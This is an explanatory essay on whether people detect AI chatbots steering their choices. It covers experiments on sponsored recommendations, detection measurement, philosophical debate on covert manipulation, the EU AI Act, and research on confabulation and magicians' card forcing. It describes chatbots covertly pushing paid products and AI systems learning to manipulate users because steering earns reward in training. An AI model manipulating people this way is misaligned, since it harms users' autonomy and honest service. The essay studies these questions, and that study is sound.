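# Would People Notice an AI Steering Their Preferences? Detection, Endorsement and Invisible Influence

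## What a target of influence could notice

Conversational AI systems now advise people on shopping, politics and private life, and the companies that run them can instruct them to favour particular answers. Whether people notice depends a good deal on what counts as noticing, and a small case helps to pull the possibilities apart. A woman called Ruth asks an online bookshop's chatbot to help her choose a novel for a long train journey. The shop has told the chatbot to favour certain titles, because their publisher pays for each sale. Left to herself, Ruth would have bought a detective story. After ten minutes of chat she buys a family saga, one of the favoured titles, and is quite happy with it. (The case is invented, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran an experiment very like it.)

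Influence is any causal effect of one party's conduct on what another believes, wants or does. Steering is influence directed at a particular outcome, whether or not it is wrong, and the target is the person whose preferences, choices or opinions someone is steering. Influence without steering is common. For example, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, point out that unbalanced training data can bias a shopping assistant towards some products without anyone intending it. Ruth's chatbot does steer her, because the shop picked the titles. Whether it also manipulates her depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers still dispute (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

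Several things may have changed in Ruth. Her choice changed, since she would otherwise have bought the detective story instead of the saga. Her opinion changed if she now believes something new, such as that the saga is better written. Her underlying preference changed if she now likes sagas more than she used to, so that next month she picks another one in a shop without a chatbot. One can change without the others. If the saga was at the top of the list and Ruth was in a hurry, only her choice may have changed. Or she might have come to think the saga better but bought the detective story anyway, because her sister wants to borrow it. A researcher couldn't tell from a single purchase whether her tastes had changed, and would have to offer her new options later.

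All of this depends on the counterfactual choice, what Ruth would have bought without the influence, which nobody can observe, including Ruth. An experimenter can estimate it for a group. Werner and colleagues had a shopping assistant steer people toward one of two products and varied which product it pushed from group to group. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70 of 100 people choose product A when the assistant pushes A, and 40 of 100 choose it when the assistant pushes B. If nobody chooses a product because the assistant pushed the other one, the direction of the push decided the choice of about 30 people in 100. This compares one push with its opposite, and estimating what people choose with no push requires another group with a neutral assistant. But no one can identify those 30 people among the 70 who chose A. A man among the 70 who insists that he would have taken A regardless is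 more likely right than wrong, but no one can show that he is wrong if he is.

### Five things to notice

Ruth might notice, or fail to notice, any of these:

- that the source is an AI;
- that it has an aim, beyond finding her a book she will like;
- which way it pushes;
- that her own choice changed;
- that the change came from the push.

A person who notices one feature of an influence, such as its source or its aim, may still miss the others. Ruth, shopping online, may know that she is talking to a machine and trust it more for that reason, because she assumes a machine has nothing to sell. She would then miss its aim. If the chat window shows a first name and a photograph, she may recognize that it is trying to sell her something and discount everything it tells her, but mistake it for a human shop assistant on commission.

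She can also notice an aim without knowing its direction, as when she assumes that the shop earns more on some books than on others but has no idea which. Or she can notice the direction and miss the aim. She sees that the bookseller gave the saga four warm sentences and the detective story one flat one, and concludes that the saga must be very good. An honest, enthusiastic bookseller would have talked the same way.

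She may notice that she came for a detective story and is leaving with a saga, and attribute the change to the cover. Or she may notice no change, because she arrived with nothing definite in mind and has no earlier choice to compare with this one. The second case must be common with chatbots, since people tend to ask for advice before they have decided.

The causal link is the awkward one to assess. Ruth can tell a friend, as praise, that the chatbot talked her into buying the saga. She has then noticed the change and its cause, but not that anyone was paying for the influence. She can also have a vague sense that the conversation influenced her without being able to name the book she would have bought instead, or she can credit the chatbot with a purchase it did not cause.

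A target could notice the attempt, by recognising that someone or something is trying to steer them, or the effect, by recognising that their own choice or opinion has changed because of it. Experimenters can mark answers about the attempt right or wrong because they wrote the chatbot's instructions. They can't do the same for the effect on one particular person. Measuring people twice helps a little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had participants answer the same policy questions immediately before and after a conversation. This shows whether a person's answer changed but not why, since people's answers to survey questions also vary on their own.

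*Behavioral Priming*, which set out to replicate an experiment on whether words associated with old age affect behaviour, draws on an older classification by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which a person can be unaware of a stimulus, of their own response, or of the link between the two. Chatbot users can see the stimulus, since it is the text on the screen, but they may not know what the text is for, so the list needs separate entries for the source and the aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise separates hidden influence from hidden intent.

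### How experiments measure detection

The gentlest way to find out whether people noticed is to ask an open question afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), participants picked one of two pictures and were sometimes given the other as if they had chosen it. At the end, before revealing anything, the experimenters asked whether participants had noticed something special. Such a question doesn't make people suspicious, but it also misses things. If someone asked Ruth what struck her about the bookshop, she might talk about how slowly the page loaded.

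Researchers often start with vague questions and move to pointed ones. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, an experiment on how induced motives affect economic decisions, first asked participants what they thought its objective was, then whether one part of the session might have influenced another, and later whether they had ever felt deceived. Researchers then have to decide which answers count as awareness, and that decision alone can change the share of people who "noticed". The experiment used two definitions. The looser one included anyone who admitted that the activities could have affected their decisions, even with a remark as loosely related as "the puppies made me happy". The narrower one required something like "The puppies made me nicer".

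Direct questions are simpler to score. Salvi and colleagues asked participants to answer yes or no to whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations, while Werner and colleagues asked whether participants believed that the assistant was trying to influence their choice. Ruth could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second, because she can notice that recommendations favor one option without seeing an aim behind it. Velez and colleagues asked about both, using five-point scales to rate whether the chatbot was "trying to persuade" and whether it felt biased.

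A researcher can also collect reports during the conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) put a small flag beside each of the chatbot's messages for participants to click if they suspected a manipulative tactic. Afterwards, they asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how present such tactics had been. The flag lets participants report a suspicion as soon as they have it, but it also alerts them to the possibility of manipulation.

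Asking people to name the favoured item is more demanding. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants who reported bias then saw a list of all the books from their session and picked those the assistant had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of their picks that were sponsored, and participants who reported no bias scored zero. One book in five was sponsored, so a suspicious person picking at random would average about 20%. The score also combines noticing bias with identifying the sponsored books. A group average of 20% could mean that a fifth of the people reported bias and picked only sponsored books, or that two fifths reported bias and half of their picks were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues therefore also report the two parts separately.

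Pupil size may also show that a person has noticed something, because pupils widen with arousal and surprise. Grassi and colleagues showed each returned picture for five seconds before the participant spoke, tracked pupil size, and compared swapped pictures with unswapped ones. This measure is useful because it doesn't rely on participants' answers, which politeness may influence. But a wide pupil shows only that something registered, not what it was, so Ruth's might widen at the price of the saga.

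A weaker method infers awareness from ratings of something else. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated how likeable and convincing they found a steering chatbot and a neutral one, and the paper treats similar ratings as a sign that they were unaware of the influence. The ratings are weak evidence of that, because Ruth could know exactly what the bookshop is doing and still like its chatbot very much.

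### Why a detection rate means little alone

Suppose the bookshop asks 100 users whose chatbot favoured certain titles, and 100 whose chatbot favoured none, whether the recommendations were biased. The numbers are invented.

| | Answered "biased" | Answered "not biased" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steered users | 40 | 60 |
| 100 unsteered users | 30 | 70 |

The detection rate is the share of steered people who report steering, here 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of unsteered people who report it, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Some people suspect steering even when there is none, so the detection rate alone overstates how many people noticed the chatbot steering them.

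If steered users who noticed nothing answer "biased" as often as unsteered users do, 30% of the time, we can roughly estimate the share *p* of steered users who really noticed. Solving 0.40 = *p* + 0.30 × (1 − *p*) gives *p* of about 0.14. So perhaps 14 in 100 steered users noticed, and the other 26 who answered "biased" would have done so anyway. In a more trusting group, where 20% of steered users and 2% of unsteered users answered "biased", the detection rate would be half as high, but the same calculation would give about 18 in 100 who really noticed.

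Signal detection theory, a standard tool for this problem, measures the two tendencies separately. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines sensitivity as how well a judge can tell signal from noise, and bias as how readily the judge reports a signal. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the answers carry no information. The suspicious crowd in the table scores about 0.27 and the trusting one about 1.21.

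The same problem applies to judgements about the source. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), an experiment on synthetic voices in phone scams, measured both rates because overall accuracy can hide a bias towards one answer. A listener who answers "AI" to every clip will correctly identify every AI voice. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) likewise had people judge their human teammates as well as their AI ones. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) asked people who had seen no AI label whether they had seen one, which gives a false alarm rate for the label.

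A study must also decide how to count undecided answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) excludes "not sure" answers from its rates. If 40 of 100 steered users answer yes, 30 no and 30 "not sure", the detection rate is 40% with the undecided answers included and 57% without them.

Measuring a false alarm rate also requires a group with nothing to detect, and not every experiment has one. Velez and colleagues included one by giving some participants an unmodified chatbot. But Salvi and colleagues promoted some books to every participant, even those who used an ordinary search page, so a "yes" was never strictly a mistake.

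### What silence leaves open

False alarms inflate the count of people who noticed, but silence can lower it, because most of these measures count a person who reports nothing as having noticed nothing. Ruth might tick "no" because she saw nothing. She might also have seen that the saga was getting special treatment and not cared, since shops push books all the time and she liked the look of this one. Or she might have seen it and minded a little, but said nothing because complaining about free advice felt rude.

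Grassi and colleagues call noticing without reporting "covert detection". They asked participants who had not reported a swapped picture to choose from a list of reasons: they had hesitated to speak up, took the swap for part of the experiment, did not care, thought the computer had gone wrong, or thought they had pressed the wrong key. The wrong-key answer is the hardest to classify. People who gave it did notice, in a sense, because they saw that the outcome did not match their choice, but they blamed themselves, so noticing did not protect them from whoever made the swap. Pressing participants harder would lead some of the silent ones to report what they noticed, but it would probably also produce more false alarms.

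People's actions also don't show what they noticed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded whether participants followed the chatbot's suggestions separately from flags and ratings, and the book case shows why that makes sense. Ruth might recognise the push and still buy the saga because it sounds good, while another customer might notice nothing and turn it down because she read it last summer.

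## Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Suppose that Ruth does recognise the push and buys the saga anyway. Some philosophers would deny that the bookshop has manipulated her, whatever else it did wrong, because they accept the covertness thesis, that manipulation is by definition hidden from its target. The thesis matters to anyone who hopes that people can protect themselves from manipulation by noticing it.

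### The argument for the thesis

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defend an influential version of the view that manipulation has to be hidden. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, such as the tendency to follow the crowd. An influence is covert if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. So if the chat window has a plain notice that publishers pay for recommendations, the shop has not hidden the influence from Ruth, even if she misses it because she doesn't read the notice.

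The definition is meant to mark manipulation off from its neighbours. Persuasion, in the narrow sense used here, offers people reasons that they can weigh. Coercion narrows their options until only one is reasonable, as a robber does with a gun. Persuasion is nearly always acceptable and coercion nearly never is, but in both cases the target usually knows what is going on. The argument runs roughly like this:

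1. Everyone is under many influences all the time, and most of them don't take our decisions away from us.
2. Our decisions remain ours because we can reflect on these influences, understand them and allow for them.
3. Once people learn that someone is trying to influence them, that knowledge enters their deliberation like any other fact.
4. So an influence that the target knows about leaves the decision with the target.
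5. Manipulation takes the decision away, by directing people to act for reasons they can't recognise.
6. So nobody succeeds in manipulating a target who knows about the influence.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weak point. Ruth may know that the shop earns money on the saga and resolve to discount the chatbot's praise, but she has no idea how much to discount it. Knowing about an influence makes it possible to allow for it, but people can still misjudge how much to allow. Premise 5 has critics too. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who blames online technology for a loss of autonomy has to show the loss by experiment.

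### Manipulation in plain sight

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill to argue that the covertness thesis, the view that manipulation must be hidden, is false. Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk concludes that Mike manipulates Janice openly, since she can see what he wants and how he is trying to get it.

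Another of Klenk's cases is closer to AI. Zaire is an online marketer and an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She recognises that they are targeted at her and does her best to ignore them, but still begins to have doubts about not having children.

Susser and colleagues suspect that most such manipulators tried to hide their strategy and failed. They would call a habitual guilt-tripper manipulative for repeatedly attempting manipulation, but they say an attempt succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. This account doesn't fit Mike, who gets his way without hiding anything.

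Defenders can also redescribe the case as persuasion or coercion. If Janice knows what her father is doing and assents, he has persuaded her, perhaps with a bad reason; if she doesn't assent, he has coerced her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) rely on this division in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* when they conclude that covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. Klenk himself considers this the strongest point in the thesis's favour, because anyone who gives up covertness needs another way to tell manipulation from coercion. But Janice stayed because she couldn't stand the guilt. She could have gone to New York, so Mike didn't coerce her, and she may still think the trip was a good idea, so he didn't persuade her either.

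Even specialists have different intuitions about these cases. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, the philosopher Werner (2024) lists Barnhill, Klenk and two others as accepting that manipulation can be open, Susser and colleagues as rejecting this, and Marcia Baron as somewhere in between. Baron thinks that a tiny amount of dishonesty may be enough to make a display of emotion manipulative. That would help the defenders if Mike is exaggerating the fear a little.

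It is easier to show that influence can go unnoticed without being manipulative. A nurse who assists at an operation has a large effect on a patient who is unaware of it, but the nurse isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk gives this example in a footnote and doesn't press it as an objection, because defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden don't claim that all hidden influence is manipulation. So a researcher who shows that an AI changed people's choices without their noticing has not yet shown that it manipulated them.

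Klenk's further objection doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. A car salesman plays on a buyer's pride ("imagine what your colleagues would think") and the buyer sees through it. The covertness thesis implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk finds it odd that whether the salesman's act is manipulation should depend on how alert the buyer was. He adds that the thesis seems to give victims a duty to be alert, and that governments that accept it may be tempted to educate the public when they should be restraining the sellers.

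The objection about alertness is weaker than the one about the guilt trip. Whether a lie deceives anyone also depends on whether someone believes it, but no one concludes that a failed lie was innocent or that people who fall for lies are to blame. Susser and colleagues can say that the salesman attempted manipulation, which is bad enough. The objection about policy is harder to answer, because education is the cheaper option.

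### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's alternative focuses on the manipulator, who wants the target to do, think or feel something and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the target any reasons there may be for doing so. He first called this "careless influence". Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renames it the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators put great effort into it.

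On Klenk's account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their methods show people good reasons to act. A parent may care very much that a small child has good reason to wear a coat, and still use whatever trick gets the coat on. Klenk counts this as manipulation, though he suspects it is often permissible. A politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they happen to win votes is also manipulating them, and in both cases it is manipulation whether or not the child or the voters notice.

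An algorithm that picks the next video on a website to maximise clicks, such as YouTube's "watch next" (Klenk's own example), may have no intentions. But the 2024 version of the account requires only a function, and this algorithm's function is to get people to click. It might show a man with a dripping tap a video about replacing washers, and a lonely teenager an extremist rant. Although the man had an excellent reason to watch and the teenager had none, both recommendations count as manipulation, because the algorithm chose each video by predicting a click. They would still count as manipulation if the website published its ranking formula.

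This account gets something right, because people can fully understand such a system and still object to how it treats them. But it is very broad. Most sellers don't care whether their pitch reveals the buyer's reasons, and Klenk accepts that a great many economic transactions will count as manipulative. He replies that manipulation in his sense need not be wrong, although he admits that classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative remains a problem. If the washer video counts as manipulation, we can no longer tell from the label whether to worry about something, and we need a separate test of harm or wrongfulness.

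Mike's case, the best-known counterexample to the covertness thesis, is awkward for Klenk's account as well. Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, and her parents' fear is arguably a reason for her to stay at home. If he keeps mentioning their fear because he wants her to see that reason, he is not indifferent, so he isn't manipulating her on Klenk's account either. On that account, he manipulates her only if he would have said whatever worked.

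### Hiding the aim or the mechanism

The best reply for those who think manipulation must be hidden is that the act can be in full view as long as something important about it, such as its aim, stays hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield, who requires only that the method make the manipulator's intentions deniable. A hidden aim fits Ruth's chatbot well, since she reads every word without knowing what the words are for. It also fits reverse psychology, where the target hears the request but doesn't know its purpose. But it doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, or friends who press someone to smoke. The encyclopedia also casts doubt on the appeal to deniability, because nagging can work even when its aim is undeniable.

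The other thing that might be hidden is the mechanism. Susser and colleagues write that an influence is hidden if the target isn't conscious of the manipulator's strategy at the time. Zaire knows who is targeting her and why, but she may not be able to tell how the hundredth picture of a baby is affecting her. Defenders of the thesis could say that this part was hidden. But people seldom know how any influence works on them, including a friend's honest enthusiasm for a book. If a hidden mechanism is enough, covertness no longer distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, and the purpose of the thesis was to distinguish them.

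The word "manipulation" may cover two things, trickery and pressure, as Joel Rudinow proposed in one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject. A trick has to be hidden from its target in some respect, while pressure can be obvious. This account fits the cases better than either the covertness thesis or the indifference view, but it doesn't explain what tricks and pressure have in common.

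The two camps may also be partly addressing different questions. Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively, which depends on the manipulator, from being manipulated, which depends mainly on the target, and he admits that his account covers only the first. A defender of the covertness thesis could therefore fall back on the claim that nobody is successfully manipulated while aware of it. Klenk has some sympathy for this response but replies that the thesis was always about the manipulator's conduct. For research on detection, though, the target's side matters more.

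### Covertness without intentions

Many philosophers hold that manipulators must have intentions. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat Baron's example that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying you hadn't realised you were doing it. If that is right, and if software has no intentions, a chatbot can only be somebody's tool, as Ruth's is the shop's. But Carroll and colleagues are concerned with systems that learn to steer people without any designer wanting them to, for instance by imitating manipulative text from the internet or because steering wins approval during training. They describe possible definitions of manipulation by such systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

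A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram of causes and effects. If a path leads from the system's actions to its reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks over many weeks can gain by making its users easier to please later. It may never learn to do so, which is why the paper treats intent separately.

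A system intends a behaviour, in the sense used here, if one can understand it as planning how that behaviour affects some objective. This is a thin definition that involves no claim about machine minds. A possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to maintain its influence.

Harm depends on whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. Assessing it again requires knowing what they would have chosen otherwise, and also judging which changes in a person are bad. For example, a news recommender that changes someone's beliefs may simply be keeping them informed.

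Carroll and colleagues call a system covert to the extent that people don't know how it is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer. ("Trying" has the same minimal sense here as "intent".) Covertness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what people know, so a system can be covert without concealing anything, simply because people don't understand what it is doing. Its designers may not understand it either.

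This is difficult to measure because people may be wrong about what a system does, and asking whether it changed them in some particular way may lead them to say yes. The paper suggests instead measuring how poorly people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict its behaviour. But Ruth could know nothing about language models and still know that the shop takes money from publishers, or she could be an engineer who builds such models and not know that this one has been told to sell her a saga. Carroll and colleagues leave open what exactly a person must be unaware of.

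### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The words "beyond a person's consciousness" apply only to the subliminal techniques. The European Commission's original proposal covered only those, and the European Parliament had the manipulative and deceptive techniques added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads it as applying even where nobody intended to manipulate.

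The law covers more than manipulation that the individual doesn't notice, though the same analysis describes that as the provision's target. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, also mentions techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so European lawmakers have not adopted the covertness thesis.

How much the subliminal half covers depends on what has to be "beyond a person's consciousness". The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* cites an example from the Commission's guidelines of images that are technically visible but flash past too quickly to register. A chatbot's text is different because the user reads it. Commenting on a draft of the law in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) recommended a broader definition from earlier research. It counts a technique as subliminal if the person is likely to be unaware of the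 attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and beliefs. Each of these would need a separate check. They consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warn against relying on it alone, and they too give guilt trips as an example.

A hidden or manipulative system breaches this article only if it also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Ruth's bookshop would not breach it, since an enjoyable novel is not a significant harm. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about cases where the harm builds up slowly, such as a chatbot that reinforces a user's low mood over months of seemingly trivial conversations. Krook argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent this, and that telling users they are talking to a machine won't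 either, because the harm can occur even when they know this.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published its non-binding guidelines two days later, as Radel-Cormann notes for the Observatory. In June 2026 the EU amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions, and a ban on "nudifier" apps. ALFIE's November 2026 summary, *EU AI Act implementation*, lists delays to some duties, lighter obligations for smaller organisations, and new restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. None of these changes is directed at the manipulation clause.

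### What follows for detection

If the covertness thesis is true, all manipulation is undetected. Suppose a chatbot tries to steer 100 people, and 40 of them actually recognize its strategy during the conversation. The chatbot has then failed to manipulate those 40, whatever they choose afterward. Anyone it did manipulate is among the other 60, along with people it didn't influence. It would make no sense to ask whether noticing protects people from manipulation, because the definition guarantees that it does.

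If the covertness thesis is false, detecting manipulation isn't enough to end it, as when Janice sees everything and still cancels her trip. Experiments can then test whether people who notice the influence can also resist it, and in some of them people were still influenced after a warning. But this question doesn't depend on whether the influence is called manipulation, so someone who accepts the covertness thesis can still ask how many of the 40 bought the saga, and how many of them would have bought it from a neutral chatbot.

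## What people can tell about the causes of their own choices

Customers may not be able to say reliably whether a chatbot changed what they bought. Psychologists have been wary of such self-reports since Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. On this view, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests has probably inferred the cause rather than observed it in his own mind. He would have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, thought of the guests, and checked that no one he strongly disliked was there. He may well be right, since common ideas about causes often are, but a stranger could have made nearly the same inference.

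### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous example, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it only to avoid seeming foolish.

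A shopper who took the rightmost pair because of where it lay, and then praised its knit, was confabulating: sincerely giving a reason that was not the real cause of her choice. She wasn't lying, because she believed what she said. But nobody can tell which shoppers did this. (Experiments that secretly swap people's choices get round this, because the experimenter knows that the person never chose the thing they are defending.)

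In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", which hinted at the answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, memorising such pairs doubled the frequency of the hinted answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. But depending on the word, the number who reported an influence ranged from zero to 244% of the number whom the pairs had probably influenced, so even when asked directly, some students missed a real influence and others reported one that hadn't occurred.

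An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows both errors in the same people. Maier asked them to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of those people said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

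People can also fail to notice that their opinion has changed. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools, then put the students in discussion groups with a well-prepared stooge who argued against their views. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that the answers would be checked. On average, the students who had favoured busing recalled having opposed it, while students who had not been through the discussion remembered accurately. No student said that the discussion had changed their mind.

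### How outsiders compare

People who misreport the causes of their choices may be inferring those causes, or they may be observing them badly. To tell which, Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on a job applicant. The experimenters varied five facts about her between readers, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments of an applicant.

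| Rating of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy with clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers judged very accurately what had affected their ratings of intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good credentials suggest intelligence. But the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were close to worthless, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same ideas about causes. They proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

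If they are right, people will not report an influence that nobody thinks of as a cause, such as the order of a list, however strong it is, and they will sincerely deny it if asked. A company could steer its customers this way, and the customers' assurances that they had chosen freely would show only that they couldn't think of a likely cause. This is the argument from the stockings study to the claim that people would miss an AI's influence on themselves.

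The theory doesn't support that claim for every kind of influence. It implies that people will report a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. A man knows why he dislikes a stranger who has just hit him. Ten minutes of praise from a chatbot for a family saga is also noticeable, and it is a plausible reason to buy one, so Ruth may well name it. She might name it even if it had made no difference. When Nisbett and Wilson showed people a film while a power saw ran in the hall, 55% said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect. Ruth is more likely to overlook the order of the recommendations, or the good review of the detective story that the chatbot left out, because people rarely cite things that didn't happen.

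### Taking the magician's card

Magicians steer people's choices deliberately, whereas nobody in the stocking study was trying to make people choose the rightmost pair. In a technique called forcing, a magician gets a spectator to take a particular card while the choice seems free. *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015) tested one such trick on campuses and streets in Vancouver. Olson, a professional magician, flipped through a deck in about half a second and asked people to choose a card by glancing at it. He let one card show for longer than the rest. In 105 usable trials, 103 people (98%) chose that card, and 91% of them said they had felt free to choose any card.

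Hardly anyone would pick a given card by chance, so Olson must have steered almost all of these people, which makes this stronger evidence about individuals than the stockings study. But their explanations were better than the headline suggests. He asked 61 of them why they had chosen the card, and 32 had no reason to give. Eleven said that they had clearly seen only one card, and eight that it had stood out. Those 19 came close to the truth, and may have missed only that Olson had arranged this. The remaining ten confabulated. Eight of them mentioned the card's bright colour, which people did even when the card was black.

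People may also give polite answers to a magician standing in front of them, and several said afterwards that they had felt nervous or under pressure. The results were much the same when a research assistant asked the questions. More importantly, nobody asked people who had chosen from an honestly riffled deck whether they felt free, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the 9% who didn't feel free.

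Olson and colleagues then ran the trick on a computer. Each of 43 students watched 28 rapid series of 26 cards, and one card in each series stayed on screen about three times longer than the others. The students chose that card 30% of the time, compared with about 4% expected by chance. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything, 7% mentioned that one or more cards had stayed longer. When the experimenters told them what had happened and asked whether they had noticed, 60% said yes, though such a leading question can prompt people to say yes when they hadn't noticed. Those who said they had noticed still chose the long card in 23% of trials, and about a quarter of them reported doing so knowingly.

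Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, studied a subtler method devised by the British illusionist Derren Brown. While asking a spectator to think of a card, the performer sketches a diamond shape with his hands and points to three places in the air, hoping they will choose the three of diamonds. Of 90 people who saw the trick live or on video, 16 (17.8%) chose it, compared with about 2% expected by chance. None of the 23 people who watched a version without the hints chose it. The hints seemed to influence mainly the number, since 35 of the 90 people chose a three of some suit, but they did not choose diamonds significantly more often than the group that saw no hints.

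People who named the three of diamonds rated their freedom at 83.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for everyone else, which is not a reliable difference. Someone can see a hint and still feel free to ignore it, so these ratings don't show that people noticed nothing. 72% reported seeing at least some of the gestures, but seeing them made no difference to which card they named. Most seem to have missed the link between gesture and card. Of the 35 who named a three, only seven claimed to know why, and only three of those seven mentioned anything related to the gestures. One person explained, "I always seem to count in 3s, and diamond because I hate jewellery."

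The forcing results have replicated fairly well, although the success rates vary. An earlier team got only 45% of people to take the long-exposed card, perhaps because they showed it more briefly than Olson did. Pailhès and Kuhn report that 15.4% of another 240 people named the three of diamonds, but they were repeating their own work. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* confirmed a trick that relies on where cards lie in a row, with 52% of people taking the third from the left, close to magicians' estimate of 57%. People avoided the ends of the row in that trick but favoured the right-hand end with the stockings, so position can affect choices, but the preferred position varies.

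The field of social priming, in which a passing word or image supposedly alters unrelated behaviour, has a much worse record. Pailhès and Kuhn acknowledge that several of its well-known results have failed to replicate. They think their trick works more simply, by making the number three come to mind more easily. Of the 90 people who saw the trick, 74 named a card other than the intended one.

### Other people, but not me

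People sometimes accept that an influence works on others but think they are an exception. The bias blind spot is the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. The third-person effect is the related tendency to expect a message, such as an advert or propaganda, to influence other people more than oneself.

Nisbett and Wilson describe such an exception, though it involved a pill rather than a message. Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a dummy pill and then electric shocks of rising strength. Those told that the pill would cause palpitations and trembling could blame it for these symptoms, and they put up with four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks. But only 3 of 12 said afterwards that they had connected the symptoms with the pill. When the experimenter explained the theory, people typically found it very interesting and said that many others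 would probably react that way, but that they had not. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that people in his own experiments had responded the same way.

This pattern has exceptions. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. Their participants denied that the others had affected them, and people who only read about the experiments predicted no effect on themselves or on anyone else. Here the error seems to come from a shared belief that bystanders don't affect whether anyone helps, oneself included.

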